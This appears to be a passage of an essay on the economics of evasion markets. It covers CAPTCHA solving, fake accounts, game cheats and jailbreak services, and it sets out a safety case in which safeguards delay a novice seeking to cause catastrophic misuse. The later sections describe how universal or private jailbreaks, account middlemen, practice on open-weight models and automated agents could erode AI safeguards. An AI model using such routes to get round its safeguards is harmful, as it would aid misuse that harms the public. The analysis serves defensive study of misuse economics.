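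The third definition suits most operators best, but someone has to compare the harm to victims with the burden on users. Suppose that each year a new check would prevent $50,000 of fraud and take 10 seconds of each user's time. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about 4 cents per user, or $42,000 for a million users, so the check is barely worth having, and it would not be worth having if there were two million users and the same amount of fraud. The comparison is much harder when the harm is a small chance of a catastrophe, because there are too few past cases to estimate it from.

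### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many people neglect basic security and come to no harm. Herley, partly in work with Dinei Florêncio, explains why by starting with the attacker's finances. A profit-seeking attacker's average gain has to exceed the average cost, including every failed attempt and the work of turning access into money.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. Other attacks take effort for each victim. If a mass mailing costs $100 and reaches a million people, it breaks even when the average recipient is worth a hundredth of a cent. A fraudster who spends $10 worth of time on each victim needs them to be worth 100,000 times as much, and so has to find the few people with a lot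 to steal.

Good targets are also hard to find. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. Herley shows that the attacker must find a visible sign about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

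Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. An attacker who learns the name can get into the account, but almost nobody can make a living this way, because learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

A thief who breaks into a bank account with a stolen password may still earn nothing, because banks can reverse most transfers. To keep the money, the thief needs a "money mule", who receives it and sends it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this trade more than the supply of passwords does, much as bank accounts limited counterfeit sellers. In a talk, Herley adds that attackers also compete for the same victims, which lowers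 everyone's returns.

The theory explains spam well. Storm's operators could survive on one order per 12 million messages because another message cost them almost nothing.

CAPTCHA farms don't fit as well with Herley's argument that an attack stops being scalable if any of its costs grow in proportion to the number of victims. Herley mentions a small charge per email as a possible remedy for spam. Solved CAPTCHAs and phone codes add the same kind of charge to bulk account creation, which has survived because the charges were small compared with what the accounts could earn.

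A bigger gap is that many buyers aren't trying to make money. People who cheat at games want to win, students want a grade, and political campaigns want influence. Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money and notes that others often have what they want as soon as they gain access. The theory can therefore explain sellers in every evasion market but only some buyers.

### Crime as a start-up

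*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares the growth of a new kind of cybercrime to that of a technology start-up, which has to pass through six stages. All six appear in evasion markets.

A market first needs certain preconditions, such as Roblox's rule requiring age scans. Barriers to entry also matter, and they are low for shadow APIs because sellers can use free software for most of the work. The business then needs a way to grow, which spammers found by working on commission for affiliate programmes. It may meet a bottleneck, such as a shortage of phone numbers. It also needs defenders to be absent or ineffective, as they seem to have been against the hacked websites that manipulated search results. Finally, growth stops when the market is saturated.

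Hughes and colleagues describe saturation in romance fraud, where forum users complain that potential victims have become wary of automated conversations. Some argue that a real person's attention is now worth more. Automation made the fraud cheap to expand, but the expansion reduced earnings per conversation.

Criminal businesses also differ from other start-ups in having no investors. A post about the paper on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares their finances to those of "an ice-cream stall", because they have to pay for everything out of profits. This helps explain why persistent complaints hurt counterfeit software sellers so much, since they had no outside money to carry them through several bad months.

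The framework also highlights jobs that are easy to overlook. Booters are services that knock websites offline for a fee. In the slides for *Booting the booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues report that interventions against them work, and call this "unusual". Police made arrests and took services down, and a large forum closed its booter section. The researchers recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, whose work takes some skill but is tedious and low in status. *Crime is boring* similarly describes much of modern cybercrime as dull maintenance by badly paid contractors. Someone who has to find a new jailbreak every week may also decide the work isn't worth the money.

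The framework is less convincing as a forecast, because almost any failure can be matched to one of its stages afterwards, whether it came from a bottleneck, a defender or saturation. Before Google restricted phone numbers in 2014, an analyst could have used the six stages to identify numbers as a possible bottleneck, but not to predict how far prices would rise or how soon merchants would find other carriers.

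### Comparing the markets

It helps to compare the markets by the defender's repair time (how long a bypass lasts) and the seller's payback time (how long it takes to recover the cost of making one). A seller who can't recover that cost before the repair will eventually stop making bypasses.

| Market | Repair against payback | Scarce input | Buyers' margins | Legality | Substitutes | Cost of false positives | Who can tell whether it works |
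|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solving | Redesigns ruined early software but not farms | None | Thin for spam | Sellers advertise openly | Human or AI solvers | Lost time, abandoned sign-ups | Both sides, within seconds |
| Fake accounts | Merchants are paid before suspension | Phone numbers | Thin for spam, less relevant in politics | New bans in Russia and Britain | Numbers from other countries | Exclusion of people without ID | Buyer quickly, platform often later |
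| Spam for counterfeit goods | Domains pay back quickly, bank accounts slowly | Bank accounts | Thin per message | Illegal goods | Other payment methods, for few customers | Lost mail, blocked payments | Spammer, by testing filters |
| Search ranking | Demotion can take months | Sites with a good reputation | Often wide | Mostly legal | Advertising, AI answers | Lost traffic for honest sites | Neither side with certainty |
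| Game cheats | Updates interrupt some cheats half the time | Skilled programmers | Buyers want to win, not profit | Companies sue sellers | Rival cheats | Intrusive software, wrongful bans | Buyer, within minutes |
| Jailbreak services | Public jailbreaks last days or a week | Working jailbreaks | Small for most beginners | Often sold on criminal forums | Free jailbreaks, open-weight models | Refusal of legitimate requests | Developer more easily than beginners |
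| Resold AI access | New accounts quickly replace banned ones | Eligible people, where there are ID checks | Wide for AI companies | Theft or breach of terms | Open-weight models | Blocked or altered answers | Buyers often can't tell |

Fast repair works best against sellers with high initial costs. The $10,000 CAPTCHA solver in the 2010 example saved $0.0005 per correct answer, so a service that used it for 100,000 correct answers a day would save $50 a day and need 200 days to recover the cost. reCaptcha changed its images within about two months of news of a solver. A farm that paid its workers per puzzle had almost no initial cost to recover.

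When sellers can replace everything else, their dependence on a scarce input seems to matter more than how quickly defenders make repairs. Twitter's mass suspension barely changed list prices, while Google's limits on cheap phone numbers raised prices for at least three months. Thomas and colleagues point out that a CAPTCHA farm needs nothing from other criminal businesses except capital, which leaves defenders with no supplier to cut off.

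Buyers' alternatives can undo a defender's work on either of these. A free uncensored model limits what anyone will pay for a jailbreak, and buyers can also switch between closed models. Many forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study said that DeepSeek's models refused less than American ones. A developer that tightens its safeguards may therefore send some abusers to a competitor, so that its own misuse figures fall by more than total misuse does.

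The law can help either side. The threat of prosecution makes sellers' costs harder to predict, but a legal seller can complain to a regulator, as publishers did about Google's rule on rented space. False positives also limit defenders, because a defender with many honest customers can't keep tightening a safeguard that blocks some of them, even if it works.

The outcome also depends on who can tell whether a bypass works. If buyers could test jailbreaks as easily as game cheats, fraud by sellers would protect AI developers less.

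Seven markets are too few to measure how much each factor contributes, especially since several factors usually change together. But no defender in the table won just by blocking attempts when the buyer had wide margins and the seller could easily replace what it lost.

### Who leaves when the price rises tenfold

The break-even condition gives very different results for three buyers: a spammer, a fraud group and a person who wants to cause one catastrophe. The spammer's figures come from the earlier webmail example, with accounts that last 500 messages. The other figures are invented.

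The fraud group contacts 10,000 people a month using a $50 bypass. One person in 5,000 loses $1,000, so the group takes in $2,000, and its expected losses from being caught are $200. The third person has $30,000 and will spend all of it.

| Buyer | Gain or budget | Cost now | Cost after the price rises tenfold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | $0.005 per account | $0.001 | $0.01 | Leaves |
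| Fraud group | $2,000 a month | $250 | $700 | Stays, with profit down from $1,750 to $1,300 |
| Person seeking one catastrophe | $30,000 in total | $500 | $5,000 | Stays |

The spammer now loses half a cent on every account. The fraud group would leave only if the price rose above $1,800 or if a free model became the better deal. Only the size of the budget matters for the third person, who isn't comparing costs with revenue. Another tenfold rise, to $50,000, would make the bypass unaffordable.

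A developer could easily mistake a fall in the number of abusers for an equal fall in danger. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 9,000 are spammers, 990 belong to fraud groups and ten want to cause a catastrophe. If the higher price drives out only the spammers, the number of abusers falls by 90%, but the ten most dangerous people remain.

The absence of past catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If catastrophic misuse happened independently at an average rate of three times a decade, about one decade in 20 would pass without any. Ten years without one would therefore not rule out a rate that most people would consider appalling. The operator of a spam filter, by contrast, can see thousands of results in a morning.

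Volume abuse provides useful evidence about supply. A phone code or a verified account costs a spammer and a terrorist the same, and both can use a jailbreak that criminals share on a forum. But its evidence about who gives up doesn't apply to attackers with other motives, because most of the people who gave up were trying to earn a living.

### Turning one success into many obstacles

Someone attempting to cause a catastrophe may need to succeed only once, but they might need an AI model's help many times along the way. Each request is then another chance for a safeguard to delay them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

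A hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

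To test all this, experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get those answers, and the developer records how long each one takes. Banning the testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer just tells them when it would have banned an account and adds to the recorded time however long a separate team needed to get a new one.

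The developer then estimates how many novices would persist for that long. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

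Safeguards change p(t) by making everything take longer. Suppose a novice needs 120 answers and can use four a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes an extra half a day, the project takes 90 days. If 40 of every 100 people who start would persist for 30 days but only ten would persist for 90, and everyone who finishes has the same chance of success, the safeguards would reduce the harm done with the model's help by three-quarters, even though people could still get every answer.

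A universal jailbreak would remove most of that protection. If it took five days to find and then worked for everything, the project would take 35 days. Rapid repair could restore the delay. If the developer closed each jailbreak after three days of use, the novice would get 12 answers from each and need ten jailbreaks. Finding them would take 50 days, so the whole project would take 80. Fast repair therefore matters even against someone who wants to succeed only once, if they need help for weeks.

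Bans work the same way. Suppose the developer bans an account after every 20 answers and a replacement takes three days. The novice needs five replacements, which adds 15 days. But if a middleman can supply a verified account within an hour, bans add almost no delay. The markets for fake and verified accounts could therefore weaken a safety case even if nobody in them sells a jailbreak. Reports to the police may help in a different way, because an arrest can prevent even a person who doesn't fear punishment from finishing.

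Clymer and colleagues also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The seller could keep selling copies, but the developer needs only one to close the gap. The developer would face the same fraudulent sellers as other buyers, and its purchases might encourage more people to look for jailbreaks.

Finally, the developer plans for the safeguards to fail completely. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. Both periods are illustrative. A developer may therefore be able to keep risk acceptable after its safeguards fail if it notices quickly and is willing to withdraw a product that makes money.

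### What the argument assumes

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that novices need at least two weeks to succeed. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm, the safeguards could delay little, and the developer would have no time to repair them. They leave such cases, which may include some cyberattacks, as an open problem.

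The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. In practice, someone who gets a refusal might change plans or ask an open-weight model. The model treats attempts as independent, but people share jailbreaks. It assumes too that a newly released jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, although publicity could easily attract people who had never considered making one.

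The tests must also be realistic. The red team must be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices, with a strong incentive to succeed, and the experts' questions must represent what novices would ask. A developer that errs on the side of caution may overestimate the risk and restrict access for honest users without good reason.

### Buyers and bypasses the argument may miss

A government can spend far more than $30,000 and can hire experts to find its own jailbreaks. Brokers already offer up to $7 million for phone exploits that governments are likely to buy, and the $50,000 price that stopped the lone novice is less than 1% of that. State support could also remove the shortage of finance that holds back ordinary criminals, and a reader of the Light Blue Touchpaper post argued that some crime groups already have such support. But a state may also have its own skilled scientists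 and models, so a jailbreak might add less to what it can already do. Clymer and colleagues leave out state buyers, so a developer worried about them needs a separate argument.

Private jailbreaks are a problem even when the buyer is a novice, because daily repairs fix only the jailbreaks that the developer knows about. In the invented example, a jailbreak that stayed secret would bring the project back down to 35 days. The user would still have to send 120 requests through the developer's system, where classifiers or later reviews could catch some of them. Secrecy also makes a jailbreak harder to buy, so a novice who knows no skilled criminals may find only frauds.

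Automation could undermine this measurement, because Clymer and colleagues count the time people spend defeating safeguards. If 100 AI agents could divide up a search that takes one agent 50 days, they would finish in half a day. The cost of computing, rather than patience, would limit the novice. In Herley's terms, automation could make the search scalable, so that one successful program would serve many people at little extra cost.

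Developers can automate their own searches and repairs. They can also raise attackers' costs by closing accounts that send suspicious requests. If a search takes 10,000 attempts and the developer closes an account after every ten, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. These would cost $100 at 10 cents each, which a novice could easily afford, but $50,000 at $50 each. An attacker who can practise on a downloaded model first may need far fewer attempts on the developer's system, in which case even expensive accounts would add little to the total cost.
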